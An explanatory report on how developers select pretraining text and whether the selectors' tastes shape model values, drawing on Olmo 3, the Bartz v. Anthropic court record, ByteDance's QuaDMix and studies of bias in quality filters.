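# Pretraining data selection and the values of the people who do it

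## How could choosing training text give a model values?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, how a passage continues. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, its training corpus. Pretraining data selection means deciding which web pages, books, papers and computer code to include in that corpus, and how often to use each part in training. A small number of people at the model's developer do this work or set up the software that does it.

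The aesthetic, philosophical and political preferences of the people who choose a model's training text may influence how the finished model answers political questions, recommends novels and gives moral advice. If most essays on modern architecture in a corpus deplore it, a model that predicts well will tend to continue a new essay on the subject in the same tone, although nobody programmed that opinion into it. This influence is uncertain, however, because a corpus of trillions of words contains essays on both sides of most questions, and developers train the model much further before anyone uses it.

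### How a language model is made

Developers measure text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes trillions of tokens. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public record of this process, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The pretraining corpus held 5.9 trillion tokens. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days, including about 47 on pretraining and its late phases.

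Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since both patterns occur in text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls base models "autocomplete engines", though they can already act as a rudimentary assistant if the user formats a request as a dialogue.

Many developers finish pretraining with midtraining, a phase that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen corpus. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes. The size of the phase also varies. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists 8 trillion tokens of general pretraining and 1 trillion of midtraining for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the total.

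Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference optimisation, it is trained on pairs or rankings of answers to make the preferred kind more likely. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The people who write the examples and rank the answers also have preferences, but those reach the model through post-training, whereas this report is about the choice of pretraining text.

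### Where someone chooses the text

An organization other than the developer often makes the first selection of training text. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack 2024) examined 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 64% had trained on some version of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a nonprofit that had three employees at the time. Common Crawl's software ranks websites by harmonic centrality. It scores each site by adding up 1/*d* over all other sites, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. Sites that are a few links away from many others score higher and contribute more pages, so sites in communities that few others link to are less likely to appear. The crawler runs on American infrastructure, which tilts the archive toward English, and some large sites, including Facebook and the *New York Times*,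 block it.

Developers then filter the text. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Developers commonly also apply a quality filter, which scores each page, often by how closely it resembles examples that someone picked as good.

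Removing duplicates cut the Olmo 3 collection from 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Ettinger and colleagues note that the number of copies of a page is a weak sign of its quality. They discarded that signal by deleting the copies, and later repeated pages that their own classifier scored highly. How often a page appeared in the training data then depended on the developer's measure of quality rather than on how often it had been copied on the web.

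The developer then sets the data mixture, the share of training tokens that each source supplies, either by hand or by search. For Olmo 3, the team trained many very small models on different mixtures, fitted equations relating mixture to test performance, and used them to find the mixture with the best predicted performance. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes switching from a manually designed mixture for one model to an automated process for the next.

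Developers can give a small amount of text more prominence by adding it late in training. Well over half of Olmo 3's midtraining corpus was synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, including mathematics problems, question-and-answer pairs, worked reasoning and instructions. Developers now use synthetic text in the main stage of pretraining too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the pretraining of its models. For one large part of this, the team wrote templates for planning, weighing alternatives, counterfactual reasoning and other behaviours, because ordinary web text "rarely shows the behaviors we want a model to acquire". Another model then wrote documents from these templates. Specifying what the text should be like gives a developer far more control than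 choosing among pages that strangers wrote.

Developers also reuse each other's selections. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of that model's pretraining corpus came from a collection that Nvidia released. So any judgements Nvidia's staff made about good and bad web pages also shaped a model they did not build.

### What a mixture weight does

An example with invented numbers shows how much a weight can do. A developer has 9,000 billion tokens of web text and 100 billion tokens of books, and trains on 1,000 billion tokens in all. Sampling in proportion to supply would give books about 1% of the training. The developer instead chooses 80% web and 20% books. The average number of times that the model sees each token of a source is

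(share of the mixture × total training tokens) ÷ tokens available in that source.

The model trains on each book 0.20 × 1,000 ÷ 100 = 2 times. For web text the figure is 0.80 × 1,000 ÷ 9,000, or about 0.09, so the model sees less than a tenth of it. A book token therefore counts about 22 times as much as a web token, even though the web supplies four fifths of the training text.

That figure measures exposure, and the effect on the model is probably smaller. Repeating a document more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns, which is why the Olmo 3 team capped repetition at seven. Their published totals allow the same calculation for a real model:

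| Source in Olmo 3 | Available (billion tokens) | Used in training (billion tokens) | Average times seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.68 |

A token from a mathematical web page counted about eight times as much as one from the general web. Weights also varied widely within each source. In one illustrative weighting curve, Ettinger and colleagues drop the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. About one in eighty of the original documents (3.15 billion of 252.6 billion) contributed to the final web portion, though many of the rest were copies.

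Developers can weight their training sources to serve an aim they state openly. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, set out to build a model strong in German. They started from a recipe that gave 5% to all languages other than English combined, and raised German alone to 7.2% of the main stage and 15.3% of the late one. They trained on one pool of German web pages 8.4 times. They also list the sources they considered but gave zero weight, which few developers do.

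### What counts as character

"Model character" means the stable pattern of values, opinions, tastes and manner that a model shows across conversations. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) uses a similar definition, covering tone, value alignment and preferences, and lists pretraining data selection first among the design choices from which character emerges. Anthropic's *How AI gets its character*, a short tutorial, also includes traits such as wordiness and politeness. Because the pattern must be stable, a model shows a taste for free verse by preferring it across many differently worded questions. Praising it once, after a prompt that invited praise, is little evidence of a taste.

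Training text can change what a model knows without changing its character. Extra German text, for example, should make a model better at German, and may teach it more about German law, without making it value anything that Germans value. Most published work on data selection measures knowledge and skill, so it often doesn't show whether the data changed the model's values, even when it shows a large effect on the other two.

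A base model can continue a socialist pamphlet as readily as a libertarian one, so its "values" can only be tendencies. It makes some opinions more probable than others when the preceding text leaves the matter open, and it produces some kinds of character more readily than others when the text calls for an assistant.

### Three links that can each fail

The claim that the choosers' values reach the model is a chain of three:

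1. The preferences of the people who choose the text affect which text they select.
2. The selection affects the values, opinions, tastes or manner of the base model.
3. That effect reaches the assistant that people use.

The preferences of the people who select training text could shape a model's values in two ways. First, they could deliberately pick text that gives the model a certain outlook. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers openly used midtraining to instil values concerning animals. They warn that the same technique can instil undesirable values, and call for developers to disclose such interventions. Second, people could influence the model through their own taste without noticing. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) says that data curation "makes judgments about which text is worth learning from", and someone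 can make such a judgement while thinking only about quality. For example, an engineer might favour calm, encyclopaedic prose because they consider it good writing, without intending to affect the assistant's opinions.

Deliberate steering leaves traces in instructions, purchase decisions and lists of sources, but the influence of taste is harder to prove. The best evidence would come from giving different people the same pool of text and the same stated goal, then checking whether their selections differ in ways that match their views. A skewed corpus is not enough, because some skews reflect nobody's preference. For example, the location of Common Crawl's servers tilts its text toward English. Models that write synthetic text also introduce skews. The K2 Team found that 73% of the programming tasks it had generated with one model ended with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji.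 It removed the phrase, but subtler habits would be harder to catch.

This link could also fail because test scores, rather than people's tastes, drive the selection. The K2 Team chose among three candidate mixtures by their predicted results on 13 benchmarks, most of them tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and common-sense reasoning. This method leaves less room for an engineer's literary or political leanings, but people still have to judge which tests to use. When the Olmo 3 team changed its tests to emphasise question-answering, mathematics or coding, its search for a mixture produced different results.

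The cleanest evidence comes from training two models in the same way on different selections of text, then comparing their values as well as their skills. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes this kind of comparison as an experiment in which the mixture of training text is the treatment and the model's performance is the outcome. It notes that retraining a full model for every mixture is often infeasible. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of one run of their larger model at $2.75 million, assuming two dollars per processor-hour. Developers therefore rely on small models, whose results can mislead. In the K2 Team's trials, a mixture heavy in instruction-style text scored best of the three at 1.5 billion parameters, but the team predicted from its equations that the same mixture would be the worst at 31 billion. An effect on values might also shrink, grow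 or reverse as models get larger.

Some evidence suggests that data selection alone can pass a curator's preference to a model. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing among nearly identical photographs, while keeping the human-written captions fixed, shifted a trained model's answers toward the curator's preference. How much they shifted depended on the training method. Because these models used both images and text, the result makes the same effect plausible for text-only training data but does not demonstrate it.

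Matlin and colleagues stress that a controlled comparison can show that a change of data worked without showing why. If a model trained on more philosophy gives more cautious answers, the cause could be the arguments or merely the hedged style of the prose. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that much AI research analyses finished models without investigating why their behaviours emerged during training, which helps explain why evidence of this kind is scarce.

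**From base model to assistant.** A leaning in the base model matters little to users if post-training erases it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes and disputes a common assumption that pretraining supplies a "relatively neutral substrate" that later stages shape. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that pretraining leaves biases which preference training cannot easily overcome. To test this, researchers could give identical post-training to base models that differ only in their data, then compare the resulting assistants. Comparing two companies' assistants would not isolate the effect of pretraining data, because the companies also use different examples, raters and written rules in post-training. Outsiders know little about that post-training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes the deliberate training of character as largely unexplored in the public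 literature as of mid-2026.

The data could also shape the assistant without passing on anyone's preferences. Anthropic writes that it can try to instil certain values, but that the assistant's personality ultimately depends on "countless associations latent in training data beyond our direct control". If so, the text matters a great deal, but the people who selected it may not recognise their own values in the result. Showing that they had passed on their values would require experimental evidence that the assistant moved toward their preferences, not just that it changed.

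## Who chooses the pretraining data, and by what standard?

The best-documented case of a leading AI company choosing its training text comes from a copyright suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In August 2024 three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for copying their books, which it had used to train its Claude models. The court had to establish where Anthropic got its books and what it did with them, and in doing so it made public internal messages and planning papers of a kind companies normally keep private. In June 2025 it ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on the books and scan books it had bought, but could not build a library from pirated copies. The parties later settled for $1.5 billion.

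### How Anthropic's engineers picked books

Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes the procedure at Anthropic, which first built a central library of books. Ben Mann, a co-founder, downloaded about 197,000 pirated books in early 2021 and at least five million more that June, and the company added two million more in July 2022. From 2024 it bought and scanned millions of printed books. It planned to keep every book, including any it never used to train a model.

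Engineers then chose books from the library. They browsed the books and catalogue data, by hand or with software, to learn each book's language and subject and whether its author was famous. They copied the sets they believed best for training and revised those selections over time, after testing what happened when a model trained on more, fewer or different books. The selections varied between models. Two models, for example, trained on different subsets, each a fraction of the scanned books.

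Alsup said only that engineers looked up whether authors were famous, not that they favoured famous ones.

The library held too many books for anyone to choose among them by reading. The pirated part alone held more than seven million copies, and one person spending a minute on each would need nearly sixty working years. Anthropic must have selected books mostly in groups, sorted by whatever the catalogue recorded. Alsup noted in the court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) that Anthropic used ISBNs, the standard numbers on published books, to learn about languages and editions. The company also studied how the range of categories it selected, from textbooks to popular fiction, affected a model's performance. An engineer with strong views about good books could act on those views mainly by favouring one kind of book over another.

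Some exclusions had nothing to do with anyone's view of a book. Engineers removed duplicates because a model that saw several copies of one text tended to memorise it and perform worse. Outside parties sometimes asked Anthropic to take out particular collections.

### Writing an editor would approve of

The record also gives some idea of what "best" meant. According to the June 2025 order, Anthropic came to place the highest value on books like the plaintiffs' own, which had well-checked facts, well-organised analysis and gripping stories. Above all it wanted "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of", a phrase that Alsup took from an internal document. One of the company's co-founders had already suggested in January 2023 that books could teach models "how to write well" instead of mimicking "low quality internet speak", according to the *Washington Post* report excerpted in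 beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions*.

These are aesthetic judgements that people at Anthropic wrote down as reasons for choosing training text. They are therefore unusually direct evidence for the first link in the chain, that people's preferences affect which text they choose. But both phrases express preferences about prose, not politics or philosophy, and a well-edited book can argue for almost any position.

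It is also unclear whose taste the standard expresses. An engineer who looks for writing that an editor would approve of is deferring to editors. A preference for books over web pages also brings in the judgement of publishers, who chose which manuscripts to print and how to polish them. Alsup gave a commercial reason as well, which was that Claude's customers wanted it to write as accurately and compellingly as the authors did. According to the same *Post* report, a 2024 email inside Meta also described access to a digital trove of books as "essential" to competing with rivals. If several companies want edited prose because customers will pay for it, the personal taste of any one company's engineers explains less of the choice.

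Both sides had legal reasons to describe the selection as they did. American copyright law protects creative writing more strongly than factual writing, so the authors gained by showing that Anthropic wanted their books for their expression. Anthropic gained by presenting the books as data about how language works. It had also asked for judgment before trial, so the court had to draw factual inferences in the authors' favour. Alsup expressly accepted the authors' view that Anthropic chose their works for their expressive qualities. He also held it against Anthropic that the evidence had gaps. The company had handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of its data mixtures, then withdrawn it in April 2025. The quoted phrases are good evidence of what some people at Anthropic thought. The broader finding about why the company valued these books is the reading most favourable to the authors,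 and because the case settled, no trial tested it.

Anthropic (2025), however, emphasized in its motion for summary judgment that books were only a small part of a training corpus that also included scientific papers, computer code and much larger volumes of web text. The company wrote that the corpus had to be diverse in subject and style, because a model trained on a narrow range of text performs poorly. By this account, an editor's approval was a standard for only one part of the corpus. A developer can give a small part more weight by repeating it, as the Olmo 3 team did with mathematical web pages, but Anthropic plainly did not train Claude only on prose that an editor would admire.

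### Project Panama

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". The effort became known as Project Panama. Contractors cut the spines off printed books, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. At this stage, the company was trying to collect books without selecting among them. Saueurs reports in *Project Panama* that Anthropic bought tens of thousands of books at a time from second-hand dealers such as Better World Books, and sought a contractor able to scan between 500,000 and two million in six months. The dealers' stock therefore helped determine which books the engineers could later choose from.

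Anthropic was somewhat selective in the books it bought. Staff recorded details of books that the company wanted and had not yet bought in a database. Alsup attributed this partly to a measured "performance hit" that Anthropic's models suffered when it stopped training on pirated books, which led it to look for replacements that were at least as good. Landymore's *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted* reports that Anthropic has denied training any of its commercial models on the pirated copies. Both statements can be true if the affected models were research models that it never sold.

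Court records show that the Project Panama papers became public in January 2026, although Saueurs gives the date as late July. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), dated 15 January, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín told the lawyers to file the unsealed documents by noon on 21 January. The *Washington Post* published its story within a week. Price's *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (2026) quoted that story on 27 January, including its statement that the planning document had come out "last week". The trade press covered it a day later, in Hershberger's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book* (2026). Saueurs may have confused the release with the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which was issued in July.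 The phrase about an editor's approval had been public since Alsup's order of June 2025.

### Choosing by measurement

Many engineers would say that taste plays no part in this and that test results determine what stays, as in the Olmo 3 team's search for a mixture. The Anthropic record partly supports this view. Engineers there revised their selections by testing, and a fall in performance led the company to look for better books. The exhibits listed in the sealing order include a financial model that put a value on text from different sources and an ablation study of books, which is an experiment that changes or removes part of the training data to measure the effect.

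Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, went much further in automating the choice of data. In *QuaDMix*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a search over thousands of small models to decide which web pages to use and how often.

1. They started with RefinedWeb, a collection of more than 570 billion tokens of English web text. Three existing quality filters scored each page, and another classifier assigned it to one of 26 subjects, such as Health or Sports.
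2. Within each subject they combined the three scores into one, using adjustable weights, and ranked the pages. The rank *r* runs from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, so a page at 0.05 outranks 95% of the text in its subject.
3. A formula with adjustable settings converted each page's rank into the number of times it should appear in training.
4. They drew 3,000 random combinations of settings, built a training set of a billion tokens from each, and trained a separate model on each set. These models had a million parameters, which is tiny. For each one they measured the loss on a chosen set of target texts. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.
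5. They fitted a regression, a statistical model that predicts the loss from the settings alone, to 2,800 of the results and checked it against the other 200.
6. They used the regression to predict the loss for 100,000 new combinations, averaged the ten best, and used the result to select training text for a model of 530 million parameters.

The formula in the third step gives the expected number of appearances, *S*:

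*S* = [2 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ(ω − *r*)))]^η + ε, if *r* is at most ω

*S* = ε, if *r* is greater than ω

The cut-off ω is the worst rank that the developer wants to keep, and λ controls how quickly *S* falls as a page's rank approaches it. A larger η makes the best pages repeat more often, while ε lets in a little text of every quality. Each of the 26 subjects has its own four settings and three filter weights, so there are 7 × 26 = 182 numbers to choose. For example, with invented values of λ = 100, ω = 0.05, η = 0.5 and ε = 0.0005, a page ranked 0.01 gets an *S* of about 1.40, so it appears once and has a 40% chance of appearing a second time. A page ranked 0.20 has one chance in 2,000 of appearing at all.

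The search worked well by its own measure, and it didn't require anyone to read or judge the pages. Liu and colleagues compared ways of selecting text by training models of the same size and averaging their scores on nine standard tests of reading, common sense, knowledge and mathematics. Random selection scored 32.3 and the best single quality filter scored 37.4. The search scored 39.0 when its target texts came from a general collection of instructions and answers, and 39.5 when they came from the training questions of five well-known tests.

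The evidence comes from small models, though, and the predictions were not always right. The regression predicted that using the five tests as the target would improve results on all five, but the larger model did slightly worse on one of them, HellaSwag.

### Where judgement remains

People still decided what the search could find. Liu and colleagues chose an English web collection, so no setting could have brought in pages in Arabic or novels from outside the collection. They also chose the three quality filters, each of which reflects somebody's idea of a good page. They limited the cut-off to between 0 and 0.1, so the search could not keep more than the top tenth of any subject, apart from the small amount that ε lets through. They had some evidence for being strict, because when they relaxed the cut-off and kept 180 billion tokens instead of 30 billion, the average score fell from 39.0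 to 35.1.

The target texts mattered too. When the target was the five tests, the search greatly increased the share of pages about health and science and reduced the share about sports and computers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the tests they picked, and they present the ability to steer the selection by changing the target as a strength of the method. Someone who wanted a model to write good dialogue could use plays as the target, and the search would presumably favour different pages while relying just as much on measurement.

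Even how to average the scores is a choice. Of the nine tests, three measure reading, three common sense, two knowledge and only one mathematics, so a plain average gives mathematics little weight. The table compares two of the three filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, each used alone, with the search's blend of all three. The last column shows the average with the four skills weighted equally.

| Pages selected by | Reading | Common sense | Knowledge | Mathematics | Average of nine tests | Average of four skills |
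|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu alone | 41.4 | 55.5 | 20.1 | 6.0 | 37.4 | 30.8 |
| DCLM alone | 41.3 | 53.4 | 19.7 | 12.2 | 37.3 | 31.7 |
| Blend of three filters | 44.0 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 39.0 | 32.7 |

FineWeb-Edu scores slightly higher than DCLM on the first average, and DCLM leads by a clearer margin on the second. The blend beats both filters on each average, so some of the search's results don't depend on how the tests are weighted. But a developer choosing between the two single filters would have to decide how much mathematics matters, which further testing couldn't determine.

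None of the nine tests measures political opinion, moral judgement or literary taste. A data mixture chosen by these tests might still change these in a model, because people write differently about medicine than about football. Any such change would be a by-product of selecting for test scores and would not reflect the values of anyone at ByteDance. The more a developer relies on automated search, the more likely it is that any slant in the data is one nobody wanted or noticed.

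Measurement is a weaker check on taste when the aim is style. According to the sealing order in *Bartz*, the authors' lawyers argued that fiction improved a model's prose, while books on mathematics and science improved its coding. An engineer can check the claim about coding by running the programs the model writes. Checking the claim about prose requires a reader, or software trained to imitate readers, and a view of what good prose is. At Anthropic, that view seems to have been close to an editor's. A test based on that view would confirm that edited books are good training text, partly because the same preference shaped both the test and the books.

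The two cases are therefore more compatible than the rival accounts suggest. Both teams started from their own beliefs. Anthropic's engineers had beliefs about which books were best and then tested them, while ByteDance's had beliefs about which filters and tests were worth using and left the rest to a search. Neither team set out to learn whether testing makes the selections of people with different tastes more alike, so we still don't know how much the starting beliefs affect the final selection.

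### How many people decide

One figure in the *Bartz* record supports the common claim that a handful of people choose a model's pretraining data. In her January 2026 order, Martínez-Olguín described an internal Anthropic memo as dating from a time when "the data team was 4 people". She said the memo was more than two years old, so it was written in or before January 2024, when the company already had Claude models on the market.

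That is weak evidence for a general claim. It concerns one company at an early stage, and the judge made the remark only to explain why the memo was too old to need protecting. The four may have shared their decisions with others or left many of them to software. By the spring of 2025 Anthropic was telling the court that hundreds of engineers had worked on Claude, but that number covers every kind of work on the model and doesn't show how many people handled data or helped decide what to include.

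Lists of authors and contributors need similar care, because they may not show who chose the data. The *QuaDMix* paper has ten authors, all at ByteDance, who designed and tested a selection method but do not necessarily choose the data for the company's products. The contributor list in a model's technical report may include everyone who wrote a web crawler or cleaned up scanned pages alongside the two or three people who settled the mixture. A short list may leave out contractors and the outside organisations whose collections the developer reused.

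The size of the data team is also a poor guide to who makes the decisions. At Anthropic, senior leaders were involved in some of them. Alsup found that the chief executive and the head of training discussed what it would cost to buy every book in one of the pirate libraries. Mann, who downloaded the pirated collections, was a co-founder. The engineers who picked subsets for particular models worked within limits that these leaders had set.

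The case offers very little information about the make-up of the group. The court referred to the people who browsed and selected books as engineers and researchers. It had no reason to ask where they grew up, what they studied, how they voted or which novels they liked, because none of that bears on copyright. Comparing the choosers' preferences with the text they chose would require those facts. Interviews with dataset makers, or an ethnographer's account of a data team at work, could supply them. Such studies could also show what happens when two engineers disagree about a source and the test results do not show which option is better, which is when personal preference can most influence the choice.

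## Whose writing do quality filters keep?

ByteDance used three ready-made quality filters in its search for a data mixture, and someone had already decided what each filter would count as a good page. Since 2019, developers have set such standards by counting votes on a discussion site, choosing reference texts that pages should resemble, banning words, and having another language model score pages. The filter then applies the standard to millions or billions of pages that nobody at the company reads.

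### From Reddit votes to reference texts

OpenAI used votes on the discussion site Reddit to select training data for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that many Common Crawl pages were unintelligible and that filtering a whole web scrape by hand would be too expensive. They therefore collected only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, roughly three upvotes. They took the votes as a rough sign that other people had found a page "interesting, educational, or just funny". The resulting dataset, WebText, had slightly over eight million documents.

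OpenAI left the choice of pages for WebText, GPT-2's training data, to Reddit's users, so nobody at OpenAI had to admire an outlet for the model to learn from it. Reddit's users were not typical readers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 survey in which 71% of them were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In a public imitation of WebText, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* at the top.

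For GPT-3, OpenAI used those pages as a standard for judging the rest of the web. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a small program, called a classifier, to tell WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books apart from unfiltered Common Crawl. The classifier then scored each Common Crawl page from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the first group. The paper credits Ben Mann, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Alec Radford with collecting and filtering the data.

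The team did not use a fixed cut-off. For each page, their program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which yields many small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if

random draw > 1 − score.

A setting called α controls how rare the large draws are, and the team chose α = 9. In the software they used, the draws start at zero, as NumPy's documentation specifies, so the chance that a draw exceeds *x* is (1 + *x*)^(−α). Substituting 1 − score for *x* gives

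chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^(−9).

| Classifier's score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The random draw was meant to let in some pages unlike the reference texts, but it let in very few. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, puts the discarded share at about 98.7%. That share depends on the classifier as well as on α. *The Pile* (2021), which documents an open training corpus, reports that α = 9 would keep about 6% of pages with that project's own classifier.

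The choice of reference texts affected GPT-3's data twice, because the team used them as the standard for filtering other pages and also trained on them more heavily. Training covered the team's expanded version of WebText 2.9 times on average and the filtered Common Crawl pages 0.44 times, so a token from a page that Reddit users had endorsed counted about 6.6 times as much as one that had only passed the filter.

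### A test on school newspapers

To find out whose writing such a filter keeps, Gururangan and colleagues used American high-school newspapers, which are one kind of text written in many places. OpenAI had not released its classifier, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description, with public substitutes for the reference texts. They scored 910,000 articles that 1,410 schools had published between 2010 and 2019, and matched the schools to census and education statistics.

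Among the 968 schools with enough data, average scores were higher for larger schools and for those in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest by itself. One extra percentage point of score went with any one of the following:

- a population that was 14 percentage points more urban
- a share of adults with degrees that was 17 percentage points higher
- homes worth twice as much
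- a school four times as large

All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Small effects can add up, however. Suppose one school has 2,000 students and is in a wholly urban county, in a neighbourhood where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another has 250 students and is in a county that is 80% rural, in a neighbourhood where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The study's published coefficients would put their average scores about 13 percentage points apart. GPT-3's keep rule would magnify that gap, because it is twice as likely to keep a page scoring 0.40 as one scoring 0.27.

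Perhaps the better-funded schools simply produced better newspapers. Gururangan and colleagues did not ask people to grade the school articles, so they cannot rule this out, but they did compare the filter with other measures of quality:

- **Factual reliability.** They scored about 9,900 articles from reliable news sources and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores.
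- **Essay marks.** For 12,100 essays from an English-language examination, the filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement). The question mattered far more. Essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience.
- **Literary prizes.** Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and below a collection of self-published novels.

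The filter evidently responded more to subject and style than to quality. Among student opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The main comparison between schools did not adjust for subject, so some of the gap in scores between schools in rich and poor areas may reflect what students wrote about.

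Gururangan and colleagues call the result an unintended consequence, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there wanted to favour students from expensive neighbourhoods. OpenAI's team judged Wikipedia, books and popular links to be good models of writing, and the filter passed on the habits of the people who wrote and endorsed those texts. The filter was also a poor substitute for literary taste. It ranked prize-winning drama below self-published fiction, which an editor of the kind whose approval Anthropic later sought would be unlikely to do.

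### Banned words and simple rules

Google's researchers used a blunter method for C4, the web corpus on which they trained their T5 model. They removed every page that contained any word on a list of mostly sexual terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited the corpus in 2021. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that such lists also remove non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, as well as harmless mentions of body parts and identities.

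The list also removed minority dialects disproportionately. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, measured its effect on African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They used a classifier to find documents likely to contain it and counted 447,032 in C4 before the word list was applied and 280,604 after. The list removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of the whole corpus.

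That classifier was unreliable. When speakers of the dialect checked a sample, they found none of the dialect's features in more than half the texts. Many were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The list did some of what its makers wanted, since the reviewers found inappropriate and stereotyping texts more common before filtering than after. But they still judged 29% of the sampled texts that the list let through inappropriate for a model to produce.

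Stranisci and colleagues tested the same word list and three other harm filters on recent web text. Among sentences that at least one of the four had flagged, the C4 list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The rates across all sentences would be lower, because the comparison leaves out those that no filter flagged. A different list, of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often. Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they found there. They similarly concluded that filtering out harmful text also makes vulnerable groups scarcer in the data.

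Even rules with no banned words have uneven effects. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify each site's subject and location and, for individuals, how the owners described themselves. They then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. One filter, a set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, discards pages for features such as odd length, repetition or too many symbols. It removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Jewellery designers lost 42% of their pages and illustrators 38%, whereas counsellors and self-described atheists lost 16%. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

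Lucy and colleagues read samples from heavily filtered groups and found many lists of products and specifications, on pages that had probably consisted mostly of pictures. People who express themselves visually leave little prose for a text filter to keep, so the removal of their pages does not show that the rules' makers disliked fashion or illustration. Some of the classifiers that compared pages with reference texts raised a different problem, because they behaved like filters for subject matter. A developer who used one to improve the writing in a corpus would also change the topics it covered.

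### Filters in current use

Newer standards have largely replaced Reddit votes and banned-word lists. One of the best known is educational value, which the AI company Hugging Face used to select FineWeb-Edu from its larger FineWeb corpus. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, Meta's Llama 3 model first graded 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5. A much smaller model, trained to predict these grades, then scored the rest. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more removed about 92% of the text.

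The people who wrote the grading instructions decided what "educational" meant. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) includes an adapted version of those instructions, under which pages are graded on whether they would be useful for teaching schoolchildren, with separate points for factual or instructional content, recognisable structure and accessible language. A love poem or a quarrel between friends would presumably score poorly, however well written.

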